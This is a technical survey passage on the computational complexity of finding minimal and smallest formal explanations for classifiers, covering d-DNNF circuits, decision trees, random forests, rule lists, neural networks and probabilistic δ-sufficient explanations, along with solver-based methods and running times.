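A Boolean circuit computes its output from 0/1 features with AND, OR and NOT gates. For circuits in general, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gives the output 1, so the sufficiency test is hard too. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, showed that minimal explanations take polynomial time for a large class of restricted circuits. In these circuits, known as d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form), NOT applies only to single features, and the other gates obey two rules:

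- **Decomposability:** the inputs of an AND gate depend on separate sets of features.
- **Determinism:** no two inputs of an OR gate can be 1 at the same time.

The proof needs only three operations:

- **Conditioning** replaces some features by fixed values.
- The **consistency** check determines whether the output is 1 for at least one input.
- The **validity** check determines whether the output is 1 for every input.

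To test whether a set of features is sufficient for a "yes", we condition the circuit on the instance's values for those features and check that the result is valid. For a "no", we check instead that the result is inconsistent. If conditioning, checking validity and checking consistency all take polynomial time, so does the deletion algorithm.

For d-DNNF circuits, we can do both checks in one pass from the features to the output. At each gate, we compute the fraction of the circuit's possible inputs for which the gate outputs 1. This fraction is 1/2 for a free feature or its negation. At an AND gate we multiply the fractions, which is correct because the gate's inputs share no features. At an OR gate we add them, since no two of the gate's inputs are 1 at the same time. The circuit is valid if the final fraction is 1 and consistent if it is above 0.

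Huang and colleagues use the circuit

$$\big((x_1 \wedge x_4) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_4)\big) \wedge \big(x_3 \vee (\neg x_3 \wedge x_2)\big)$$

with the input (0,0,0,0), which gets class 0. With every feature free, the first bracket has the fraction $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ and the second $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$, so the circuit outputs 1 for 3/8 of the inputs. Fixing $x_4 = 0$ reduces the first bracket to 0, and with it the whole product, so {4} is sufficient. If the deletion algorithm frees feature 4 first, it ends with {2,3} instead, which reduces the second bracket to 0.

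Two widely used kinds of decision diagram, ordered binary decision diagrams and sentential decision diagrams, are special cases of d-DNNF. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages*, an earlier version of the work, that a general condition from 2020 covered none of these three.

These results assume someone already has the circuit. Converting another classifier into one can be the hard part, as it was for STEP with most of the naive Bayes classifiers.

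Without determinism, a "no" is still easy to explain, because we can check consistency in one pass. An AND gate of this kind can output 1 if each of its inputs can, and an OR gate can if any of its inputs can. A "yes" is no longer easy to explain, because adding fractions would count some of the circuit's inputs twice, and checking validity becomes co-NP-complete.

Cooper and Marques-Silva illustrate this asymmetry with a simple case, a list of rules any one of which is enough for a "yes". Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no debts, or owns a house and has a steady job, or satisfies any other rule on a long list. The rule that an approved applicant satisfies is a sufficient set, like the path in a tree. It is hard to tell whether some of the rule's conditions would be enough, because the other rules might together cover all the remaining cases.

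### The general conditions and their limits

All these examples fit the result of Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021, journal version 2023) from the previous section. The condition for finding minimal explanations of a "yes" in polynomial time is that we can also decide in polynomial time whether a classifier in the family *always* returns "yes". The same condition applies to a "no", with "no" in place of "yes".

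The same conditions apply to finding one minimal contrastive set, because a decision has a contrastive set exactly when the classifier returns the other class for some input.

Linear classifiers, monotonic classifiers, trees and d-DNNF circuits meet both conditions. Submodular scores meet only the first, as do classifiers that require several such scores to pass their thresholds at once. For example, a bank might lend to a couple if the higher of their two salaries is large enough and the younger partner is below an age limit. If both partners meet both requirements, the approval has four minimal explanations, each with one salary and one age. We can check that an approval is certain by finding the worst case for each requirement separately.

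Rejections are harder, because we have to show that no input meets all the requirements *together*. Two linear requirements are enough to make this NP-hard for 0/1 features. Suppose the first requires a weighted sum of the features to be at least $T$, and the second requires the same sum to be at most $T$. The classifier then returns "yes" only if the sum is exactly $T$, so it always returns "no" if no subset of the weights adds up to $T$. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

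The trees so far test one feature at each node, but a **multivariate** tree can test a combination, such as whether income minus twice the debts exceeds some amount. A tree with only two such tests can encode the subset-sum example, so finding a minimal explanation is NP-hard for multivariate trees with 0/1 features and arbitrary linear tests. If the features are real numbers within fixed ranges, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because linear programming can determine efficiently whether any input with the fixed values reaches a given leaf. The survey by Marques-Silva lists a paper by Carbonnel, Cooper and Marques-Silva on multivariate trees that remain tractable to explain. Finding a minimal explanation is also hard for an ensemble of ordinary trees that vote.

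Cooper and Marques-Silva show that, for a broad range of classifiers whose score is a sum of terms, finding a minimal explanation either takes polynomial time or is NP-hard. Each term must depend on a few features with finitely many values and come from a fixed finite list of functions that meets mild conditions. Without such a result, the problem might have been neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-hard. The proof relies on a recent theorem that minimising such sums also either takes polynomial time or is NP-hard.

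An explanation does not have to start from an instance. For example, a bank might want to publish one set of conditions that guarantees approval to anyone who meets them. If every feature has finitely many values, finding a minimal such set takes polynomial time exactly when we can quickly decide both whether a classifier always returns "yes" and whether it ever does. For submodular scores, deciding whether the classifier ever returns "yes" is NP-hard. A bank using such a score could easily explain an approval it had already made, but it might be unable to find an example of an applicant it would approve.

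### Whether trees need explaining

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Marques-Silva (2023) states this position in the subtitle of *No silver bullet*, "interpretable ML models must be explained".

Path length is a weak reason to trim explanations from small trees. In the detailed results for Interpretable AI's trees, about a quarter of the features on a redundant path were unnecessary, averaged over the datasets. These paths contain at most six features, so trimming typically removes one or two, and someone who can understand an explanation with four features can probably understand one with six. Path length is a much stronger reason for the deep trees, where trimming can reduce an unreadable path of 40 tests to a readable explanation with six features.

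Even on a short path, a redundant feature can mislead readers. One published decision tree predicts that a 20-year-old offender with two earlier offences and no juvenile crimes will commit another crime. The path tests all three features, but the age and the two offences guarantee the prediction with or without juvenile crimes. Someone who reads the whole path as the explanation would wrongly conclude that having no juvenile crimes was among the reasons for predicting a new crime.

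Defenders of trees can reply that interpretability involves more than short explanations. Audemard et al. (2021) call a classifier intelligible if users can understand the explanations of its predictions and verify that it behaves as they expect. A small tree fits on one page, so a judge or doctor can check it for branches that make no sense before anyone uses it. A list of minimal explanations for individual decisions is much less useful for this check.

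The path also explains why the input reached this particular leaf. No feature on the path is redundant for that purpose, since each can be changed in a way that leads to a different leaf. This matters when the leaves contain more information than the class. In the 2020 paper, a tree predicts whether the weather is suitable for tennis. It predicts "yes" for a humid, overcast day, and the overcast sky alone guarantees this prediction. But an overcast day with normal humidity leads to another leaf, where the prediction is "yes" with 83.3% confidence. Anyone who uses the confidence as well as the class therefore needs to know about the humidity.

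A tree shows which leaf an input reaches, but explaining the class sometimes takes further computation. This is a reason to trim the paths rather than avoid trees, and Izza and colleagues say the real advantage of trees is that we can compute exact explanations for them efficiently. Interpretable AI's program took 70 seconds on average to train a tree, and removing the redundancy from all the tree's paths took less than a thousandth of that time.

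## The cost of finding the smallest explanation

For a decision tree, the deletion algorithm quickly finds a minimal explanation, but a much shorter one may exist. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard even for trees. They also proved that it takes polynomial time for linear models, where sorting is enough, and their results imply that it is probably much harder for neural networks than for trees.

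### The problem for each kind of model

A problem is **NP-complete** if it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. Likewise, **co-NP-complete** problems are the hardest in co-NP. If we can test sufficiency quickly, the question "is there an explanation with at most $k$ features?" belongs to NP, because such an explanation is a short proof, which we can check, that the answer is yes.

For a neural network, even checking that proof is hard, so the question belongs to a larger class, $\Sigma_2^p$, the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy". In this class, every "yes" answer has a short proof that we could check in polynomial time if we had a machine that instantly answered any question in NP. Complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^p$, the $\Sigma_2^p$-complete ones, are harder than anything in NP.

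| Model | Testing whether a set is sufficient | Finding a minimal explanation | Deciding whether an explanation with at most $k$ features exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, naive Bayes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Additive model, few values per feature | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Additive model made of neural networks, many values per feature | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
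| Monotonic classifier | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Decision tree, decision diagram, d-DNNF circuit | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Decision set, decision list | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Random forest | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Neural network | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

The results for neural networks rely on neurons being able to act as logic gates. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. With 0/1 inputs, $\max(0, 1-x)$ computes NOT, and $\max(0, x_1 + \cdots + x_n - (n-1))$ computes AND. We can therefore turn any logical formula into a network of about the same size. The empty set is sufficient for a "yes" from this network exactly when the formula is always true, which is co-NP-complete to decide. For the smallest explanation,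 Barceló and colleagues start from a problem about shortening logical conditions that Christopher Umans had proved $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Their hardness results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find for trees

Barceló and colleagues proved the result for trees with a reduction from a problem about graphs. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler proof that starts from the problem of finding a smallest hitting set. For example, a firm might want to hire as few interpreters as possible to cover three languages. Candidates 1 and 2 speak French, candidates 1 and 3 speak German, and candidates 2, 3 and 4 speak Polish. A smallest hitting set is a smallest group of candidates that includes at least one speaker of each language. With many candidates and languages, finding one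 is NP-hard.

We can turn it into a question about a decision tree with one yes-or-no feature per candidate. The tree returns "yes" for only three inputs, one per language, in which the speakers of that language are 1 and everyone else is 0:

- French: (1,1,0,0)
- German: (1,0,1,0)
- Polish: (0,1,1,1)

The input (0,0,0,0) gets "no". An explanation fixes some of the candidates at 0, and it guarantees "no" exactly when it rules out all three "yes" inputs. The fixed candidates must then include a speaker of each language, so the smallest explanation is the smallest team of interpreters. Here it has two members, for instance candidates 1 and 2.

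For $L$ languages and $n$ candidates, the tree needs at most $2Ln + 1$ nodes, so it can be built quickly. A fast algorithm for explaining trees would therefore also give a fast algorithm for the hiring problem. The proof for monotonic classifiers is almost the same, except that the classifier returns "yes" whenever all the speakers of some language are 1, whatever the values of the other candidates. The explanations of (0,0,0,0) are the same as before.

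Getting reasonably close to the smallest explanation is easier. As the previous section showed, we can read a tree's contrastive sets off its leaves. A greedy method repeatedly picks the feature that occurs in the most sets that contain none of the features picked so far. If 100 leaves have another class, the resulting explanation is at most 5.2 times as long as the smallest one, and this factor grows with the logarithm of the number of such leaves. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that no polynomial-time algorithm for this kind of covering problem can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP. The same limit applies to explaining trees because the interpreter construction preserves solution sizes.

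### A short explanation can still be hard to find

People can only use short explanations, so it matters whether the problem is still hard when the smallest explanation is short. The obvious method, testing every set of at most $k$ of the $n$ features, takes roughly $n^k$ tests. This is polynomial for any fixed $k$ but quickly becomes impractical.

| Features in the tree | Sets of 5 features | Sets of 9 features |
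|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 million | 1.9 trillion |
| 1,000 | 8 trillion | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

**Parameterized complexity** studies how running time depends on a number such as $k$ as well as on the input size $n$. A problem is in **XP** if an algorithm solves it in time $n^{f(k)}$, so the exponent may grow with $k$. It is **fixed-parameter tractable**, or in **FPT**, if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where $c$ does not depend on $k$. For $k = 9$ and $n = 1{,}000$, an algorithm that takes $2^k \cdot n$ steps needs only 512,000.

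Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with two NP-complete problems about graphs. In Vertex Cover, the task is to find $k$ points that touch every line. We can pick any line that is still untouched and try each of its two ends, since one of them must be in the solution. After $k$ choices we have either succeeded or failed, so there are at most $2^k$ combinations to try. In Clique, we must find $k$ points that are all joined to each other, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. Clique is among the hardest problems in a class called **W[1]**, and researchers widely believe that these problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

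Finding a smallest hitting set is harder still, at the next level, W[2]. The interpreter construction carries this hardness over to trees, so Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that finding an explanation with at most $k$ features is W[2]-hard. We should therefore not expect an algorithm that works for every tree and whose running time has an exponent that does not grow with $k$. A tree's decision may have an explanation of nine features that no known method can reliably find in a reasonable time.

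This result depends on deep trees. In the interpreter tree, the path to each "yes" tests every candidate. In a tree of depth $d$, each contrastive set read off a leaf has at most $d$ features, so a version of the Vertex Cover trick works. We pick a contrastive set that the explanation does not yet hit and try each of its features in turn. This gives at most $d^k$ combinations, and $k$ never needs to exceed $d$, because the path itself is an explanation. At depth six, the limit that Izza and colleagues set for their more readable trees, that is at most 46,656 combinations. The smallest explanation is therefore easy to find for the trees that people are most likely to read.

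Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of "yes" leaves or the number of "no" leaves, whichever is smaller. It is therefore manageable even for a deep tree, provided the tree has few leaves of one class.

They also consider explanations that do not start from an instance, such as the shortest list of conditions that guarantees approval to any applicant who meets them. For decision trees, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can find this list unless W[1] equals FPT. It is still unknown whether the problem is NP-hard, which is unusual for a problem known to be hard in the parameterized sense.

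### Models for which even a minimal explanation is hard

A random forest's combined vote is hard to explain even though each of its trees is easy to explain. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, proved that deciding whether a given set is a minimal explanation is complete for the class $D^P$. A problem in this class combines an NP question with a co-NP question, and its answer is "yes" only if both answers are "yes". Here the co-NP question is whether the set is sufficient, and the NP question is whether removing any one feature would make it insufficient. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows that finding the smallest explanation is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, as it is for neural networks.

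Making the trees smaller does not help. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a minimal explanation is co-NP-hard even if no tree has more than two tests. Their proof encodes the clique problem as a vote. Suppose ten guests come to a party, 20 pairs of them are strangers, and we want to know whether some four guests all know one another. The forest has one feature per guest, which is 1 if we choose that guest, and 407 trees:

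- For each pair of strangers, ten trees vote "no" if we choose both and "yes" otherwise, which makes 200 trees.
- For each guest, one tree votes "yes" if we choose that guest and "no" otherwise.
- The other 197 trees always vote "no".

A majority is 204 votes. If we choose four guests who all know one another, "yes" gets 200 votes from the first group and four from the second, which is just enough. If we choose two strangers, "yes" gets at most 190 + 10 = 200 votes. If we choose fewer than four guests, it gets at most 203. If we choose nobody, the forest returns "no", and the empty set explains this decision exactly when no four guests all know one another. An algorithm that finds minimal explanations would therefore solve the clique problem.

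Having few trees does help. We can merge a forest into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Three trees with 20 leaves each give a tree with at most 8,000 leaves, for which a minimal explanation is easy to find, but ten such trees could give about $10^{13}$ leaves. This growth is probably unavoidable. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that, with the number of trees as the parameter, either the problem or its complement is W[1]-hard, depending on the kind of explanation. This is true even if all the trees test the features in the same order. However, finding even the smallest explanation is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameters are the number of trees and the size of each.

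A **decision set** is a collection of if-then rules with a default class for inputs that match none of them. A **decision list** puts its rules in order, and the first one that matches determines the class. Finding a minimal explanation is co-NP-hard for both, even if no rule has more than three conditions. This is surprising because both look at least as readable as a tree.

Finding the smallest explanation is hard because several rules can together cover a set of cases that no single rule covers fully, as with the bank's list of approval rules in the previous section. Even when each rule has only three conditions, deciding whether the rules leave any gap is co-NP-complete. Limiting the number of rules helps more than shortening them, since finding the smallest explanation is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules. For a vote among several rule lists, it is fixed-parameter tractable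 in the number of lists and the number of rules per list combined.

Most of these positive results for forests and rules come from a general theorem about logical formulas on circuits. Algorithms derived from such theorems tend to have enormous running times even for small parameters, so the results are more useful for understanding what makes the problem hard than for computing explanations in practice.

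### Translating a forest for a solver

Since no fast algorithm for explaining forests is likely to exist, researchers use SAT solvers. To test whether a set $S$ is sufficient for a forest's decision, we can ask a solver for a counterexample:

1. Create variables for the features, and one more variable $y_t$ for each tree $t$.
2. Add constraints that make $y_t$ true only if tree $t$ votes against the original class.
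3. Require more than half of the $y_t$ to be true.
4. Fix the features in $S$ at the instance's values.

If the solver proves that no solution exists, $S$ is sufficient. Otherwise, the solution is an input that agrees with the instance on $S$ but gets the other class. The extra variables keep the translation small. Ji and Darwiche (2026) note in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that writing a majority vote without these variables in the standard format for SAT solvers takes exponentially many constraints.

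The translation also lets us use existing software for finding a "minimal unsatisfiable subset", a group of constraints that cannot all hold but could if we dropped any one of them. If we may drop only the constraints that fix a feature, each such subset corresponds to a minimal explanation.

In boosted trees, another common kind of ensemble, each tree contributes a number to a class's total, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Researchers first explained these predictions with solvers that handle arithmetic. According to Marques-Silva, later work uses MaxSAT solvers, which maximize the total weight of the constraints they satisfy. For each other class, a MaxSAT solver can use the trees' numbers as weights to find the input that agrees with the instance on $S$ and most raises that class's total relative to the predicted class's. The set $S$ is sufficient if the prediction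 stays the same on all of these inputs.

For decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, we can find the smallest explanation with few calls to a SAT solver. *ExplAIner* proves that a polynomial number of calls is enough whenever the sufficiency test takes polynomial time. For example, each call can check whether an explanation with at most $k$ features exists, and binary search can find the smallest such $k$. With 784 features this takes ten calls, and the solver returns an explanation whenever one exists for the $k$ being checked.

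For a forest, we have to find a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same class whatever values the other features take. A single SAT formula can encode the search for a set or the search for a counterexample, but it probably can't encode both together without becoming exponentially long. The usual solution is to alternate between proposing a set and searching for a counterexample to it.

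### The implicit hitting-set method

The smallest explanation is a smallest hitting set of the contrastive sets. A decision by a forest or a neural network can have far too many contrastive sets to list in advance, so the implicit hitting-set method finds them one at a time and stops when it has found enough to determine a smallest explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues used this method in 2018 to compute smallest explanations for neural networks.

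1. Start with an empty collection of contrastive sets.
2. Find a smallest set $H$ of features that hits every set in the collection.
3. Test whether $H$ is sufficient. If it is, return it.
4. If not, take the counterexample. The features on which it differs from the instance form a contrastive set that $H$ does not hit. Shrink this set until it is minimal, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

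One solver does step 2, which is itself an NP-hard problem, and another does step 3. The result is a smallest explanation because any explanation must hit every contrastive set, and no set smaller than $H$ hits even those in the collection. The method eventually stops because each round adds a new contrastive set and there are finitely many.

The method does well on the example where the deletion algorithm did worst, $x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge x_n)$ with every feature at 1. The minimal contrastive sets are {1,2}, {1,3} and so on up to {1,$n$}. Suppose the method finds {1,2} first. It may then try {2}, which is not sufficient, and the counterexample leads to another contrastive set, such as {1,3}. Feature 1 is the only feature in both sets, and {1} is sufficient. The method needs at most three candidates, including the initial empty set, regardless of the number of features, although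 shrinking the contrastive sets takes further tests.

The unanimous vote of 101 is a very hard case for this method. To prove that 50 votes are not enough, the method has to find, for every group of 50 voters, a contrastive set that includes none of them. Every contrastive set has at least 51 members, so the only such set is the 51 remaining voters. The method therefore has to collect all $2 \times 10^{29}$ minimal contrastive sets before it can stop. Yet majority is a linear model, for which sorting gives the answer immediately.

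A search that runs out of time still bounds the size of the smallest explanation. The size of the current $H$ is a lower bound, and the size of any explanation from the deletion algorithm is an upper bound. If $H$ has six features at that point and the deletion algorithm has found an explanation with seven, that explanation is at most one feature larger than the smallest.

The method can also list explanations from shortest to longest. After reporting $H$, it excludes every set that contains $H$ and continues searching. MARCO, the enumeration algorithm described earlier, uses the same duality but does not require the smallest candidate at each step. Each step therefore takes less computation, but MARCO may not find the shortest explanation until late in the search.

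### Running times for forests

Ji and Darwiche report the newest measurements. They convert the forest into circuits instead of calling a solver for each decision. In the first of two stages, they build a circuit for each class from a network of gates that sorts the trees' votes. This stage took at most 7.1 seconds for any of 19 datasets, and at most 324 seconds when they increased the number of trees to 1,000. However, these circuits are still hard to explain.

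The second stage converts them into a form from which a program can list all the minimal explanations of a decision, including the smallest. This takes far longer. The table shows six of the datasets, with trees of depth at most four.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Time to convert one class | Minimal explanations per decision | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 100 | 14 s | 1.1 | 0.0001 s |
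| Magic | 10 | 32 | 502 s | 6.0 | 0.04 s |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 3,155 s | 40 | 1.3 s |
| Ring | 20 | 25 | 512 s | 132 | 7.4 s |
| Ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 s | 3.5 | 0.03 s |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 s | 761 | 77 s |

The wine forest had only 403 nodes, but the circuits converted from it averaged 2.6 million nodes per class. Such a large conversion makes sense for a bank that will explain thousands of decisions by the same forest, since the bank converts the forest only once. For a single decision, a solver is usually the better choice, and Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solver methods can handle forests with more trees.

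The number of features seems to matter more than the number of trees. On the 12 datasets with at most ten features, the average number of minimal explanations per decision was between 1 and 6.4. On six of the seven larger datasets it was between 29 and 761, even though those forests had at most 25 trees.

Using a solver to find a single minimal explanation was already practical some years earlier. The experiments on widening explanations, for example, needed only seconds per decision. In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva reported that their SAT encoding scaled to forests of common practical sizes and significantly outperformed heuristic explanation methods on the vast majority of their examples. Neural networks remained much harder, and most progress on them has come from considering only nearby inputs.

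### What hardness says about ordinary decisions

The classifiers in the hardness proofs look very different from trained ones. They include a forest in which 197 of the 407 trees ignore the input, and a tree that tests every feature to recognise three particular inputs. The theorems show that any method that is always fast must exploit some property that these artificial classifiers lack, such as shallow trees or a small number of rules. Barceló and colleagues call for an analysis that focuses less on the worst case and identifies the properties that determine the difficulty in practice. The parameterized results begin to do this, but they cover only some of the relevant properties. For example, they don't explain why the decisions of the ann-thyroid forest had so few minimal explanations despite its 21 features and 100 trees.

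A solver that takes seconds for most applicants in an ordinary dataset can still take hours for the next one, and there is usually no way to tell in advance. A bank that has to answer every applicant by a deadline therefore needs a fallback. For a tree, it can always use the deletion algorithm. For a forest, even the first sufficiency test could run out of time, but the bank can keep every feature whose test did not finish. The resulting explanation is still correct, though it may be longer than necessary.

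Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. Their results support the common view that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Whether linear models or trees are more interpretable depends on the question. Finding the smallest explanation is easier for linear models, while counting how many inputs get a given class is easier for trees.

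But the difficulty of finding an explanation has little to do with its length. For the earlier linear model with 1,000 features, sorting finds the smallest explanation almost instantly, but that explanation has 251 features. For a tree of depth ten, finding the smallest explanation may take some searching, but it never has more than ten features. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition is the right notion of interpretability. For someone who has to read the explanation, its length matters more than the time a computer took to find it.

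## Explanations that hold for most inputs

A few rare exceptions can be enough to rule out every short explanation of a decision. If we tolerate the exceptions, far fewer features may do. Wäldchen and colleagues gave this idea a precise form. Keep the features in a set $S$ at the instance's values, choose all the others at random, and require only that the class stays the same with probability at least $\delta$. The set is then **δ-sufficient**:

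$$\Pr_{z}\big[\kappa(z) = \kappa(v)\ \big|\ z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big] \ge \delta.$$

Most of the theory assumes 0/1 features, with a fair coin toss setting each free feature. The probability is then the fraction of matching inputs that get the same class. When $\delta = 1$, the definition is the same as that of ordinary sufficient sets. The literature also uses the names "δ-relevant set", "δ-sufficient reason" and "probabilistic abductive explanation".

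### How much shorter the explanations get

In the earlier linear model with one feature of weight 1,000, 999 features of weight 1 and a threshold of 1,250, guaranteeing the "yes" for the all-ones input takes 251 features. If we fix only the first feature and set the others at random, the class stays "yes" as long as at least 250 of the other 999 are 1, and on average about 500 are. Subercaseaux and colleagues conclude that this one feature is enough for a "yes" with probability 0.999999. The chance of a "no" is far smaller than that figure implies. It is below one in $10^{54}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent random quantities.

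The gain is smaller when no feature dominates. In the unanimous vote of 101, certainty requires 51 votes, but 21 are enough for a probability of 99% and 16 for 95%. For parity there is no gain. If we leave any feature free, exactly half of the matching inputs have the other class, so any $\delta$ above 1/2 still requires every feature.

A high value of $\delta$ also means little unless it is compared with how common the class is. If a bank's model declines 96% of all possible inputs, the empty set is 0.95-sufficient for every rejection, so the smallest explanation contains no features.

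It is also unclear how to choose $\delta$, because a small change in it can greatly change the size of the explanation. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that for any two values of $\delta$, however close, there are linear models with $d$ features whose smallest explanation is almost $\sqrt{d}$ times larger at the higher value than at the lower. Wäldchen and colleagues add that a slight change in $\delta$ can lead to an explanation that shares no features with the first.

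### Fixing more features can lower the probability

The five-feature linear model from the section on linear classifiers has weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and a threshold of 5, and the instance is (1,0,0,1,1). If we fix only feature 1, the class stays "yes" with probability 1/2. If we also fix feature 5, the probability falls to 3/8. Feature 5 is 1 in this instance, which is the worse value for "yes". When it is free, it is 0 half the time, which raises the score, so fixing it at 1 makes "yes" less likely. Fixing it would not affect an exact guarantee, which considers only the worst case.

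Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph of a cat and a dog as "cat". Fixing the cat's pixels makes this label likely, but fixing the dog's pixels as well makes it less likely.

This breaks the deletion algorithm, whose proof relied on sufficient sets staying sufficient when features are added. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the algorithm stops too early. The example amounts to a classifier with three features that returns "no" when exactly two of them are 1 and "yes" otherwise. For the input (1,1,1) and $\delta = 5/8$, the empty set is sufficient, because five of the eight possible inputs get "yes". But freeing any single feature lowers the probability of "yes" from 1 to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps all three.

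The failure can be much worse than this. An earlier section described a classifier with 20 features that returns the value of the first, except on 19 inputs where the first feature is 1 and exactly one other is 0. When every feature is 1, the first feature alone gives the right class with a probability of 99.996%. With $\delta = 0.99$, the deletion algorithm nevertheless returns all 20 features. If we keep feature 1 and free $m$ of the others, the probability is $1 - m/2^m$:

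| Features freed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the same class | 100% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 84.4% | 99.0% | 99.996% |

An algorithm that removes one feature at a time never gets past the drop at the start.

The deletion algorithm still returns a **locally minimal** set, from which no single feature can be removed. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Marques-Silva and four co-authors show that finding such a set takes polynomial time for decision trees. For naive Bayes classifiers it takes pseudo-polynomial time, which is polynomial in the values of the numbers involved but not necessarily in how many digits they have. In their experiments, 99.8% of the locally minimal sets for trees were truly minimal, so sets that could still shrink by losing several features at once seem to be rare for trained trees.

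For some classifiers, every locally minimal set is minimal. In a linear model with independent features, each feature either helps the decision or hurts it, whichever other features we fix. Suppose we could remove several features together from a locally minimal set. If one of them hurts, we could remove it alone without lowering the probability. If all of them help, we could put back all but one without lowering the probability, and so could have removed that one alone. Either way, the set was not locally minimal. Subercaseaux and colleagues use this argument to prove the result for linear models. Arenas and colleagues had already proved it for monotonic classifiers with 0/1 features and fair coin tosses.

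Even computing the probability is hard for random forests and for binarized neural networks, whose weights and signals are all 1 or −1. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) therefore estimates it, either by sampling or with programs that approximately count the solutions of a logical formula. On the binarized networks, the resulting explanations were between one third and two thirds shorter than exact minimal ones.

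### Hardness results

To check whether a set is δ-sufficient, we have to know what fraction of exponentially many inputs get the same class. **PP** is the class of yes-or-no problems that ask whether more than half of exponentially many cases have some easily checked property. In the class **NP$^{\text{PP}}$**, every "yes" has a short proof that we could check in polynomial time if we had a machine that instantly answered any question in PP. Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding whether a Boolean circuit's decision has a δ-sufficient set of at most $k$ features is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete for every fixed $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1. The problem is at least as hard for neural networks, because they can simulate circuits. The corresponding problem for exact explanations is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, and a theorem of Seinosuke Toda implies that NP$^{\text{PP}}$ contains $\Sigma_2^p$.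 Relaxing the requirement therefore makes explanations shorter but, as far as anyone knows, harder to find.

Much of this difficulty comes from borderline cases, where the probability is almost exactly $\delta$. These cases don't matter when explaining a decision, and random sampling settles the others. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also studied an easier version, in which an algorithm need not distinguish a set with probability $\delta$ from one whose probability is lower by some fixed gap. Even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set less than $d^{1-\alpha}$ times as large as the smallest, for any $\alpha > 0$. The set of all $d$ features is at most $d$ times as large as the smallest, so this result rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

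The proof turns a logical formula into a classifier. Suppose the formula has 100 variables and we want to know whether any assignment makes it true.

1. Replace each variable by an AND of 14 new features, all of which are 1 in the instance. If we fix all 14, the variable is true. If we leave them free, it is almost certainly false, because all 14 would have to come up 1 by chance. Choosing which features to fix therefore amounts to choosing an assignment.
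2. Add a million further features, also all 1, and let the classifier return "yes" if the formula is true or if all million are 1.

If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing some set of at most 1,400 features keeps the "yes" with a probability above 99%. If none does, only the million extra features can produce a "yes", and even a probability of 1% requires fixing all but six of them. An algorithm that could tell whether 1,400 features are enough or nearly a million are needed would therefore decide whether the formula can be true.

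For decision trees, computing the probability is easy. Each leaf that does not conflict with the fixed features receives a share of $2^{-t}$ of the inputs, where $t$ is the number of free features on its path, and we add up the shares of the leaves with the right class. Finding a good set is still hard. Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient set for trees, whatever the fixed value of $\delta$, unless P = NP. Under the same assumption, none finds even a minimal one when $\delta$ is part of the input. That second result is the more surprising, because minimal *exact* explanations of trees are easy to find. (Whether it holds for every fixed $\delta$ below 1, they left open.)

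Approximation does not help with trees either. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, considers two kinds of decision by a tree with $n$ features, for any small $\varepsilon$:

- some set of at most $n^{\varepsilon}$ features keeps the class with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$;
- every set that keeps the class with probability at least $\varepsilon$ has at least $n - n^{\varepsilon}$ features.

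No polynomial-time algorithm can tell these two cases apart, assuming that the satisfiability problem for logical formulas has no algorithm that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial. This assumption is a little stronger than P ≠ NP. The proof needs it because the tree it constructs is quasi-polynomially large. The construction starts with a tree in which the two cases differ only slightly in probability, and widens the difference by running many independent copies of that tree one after another.

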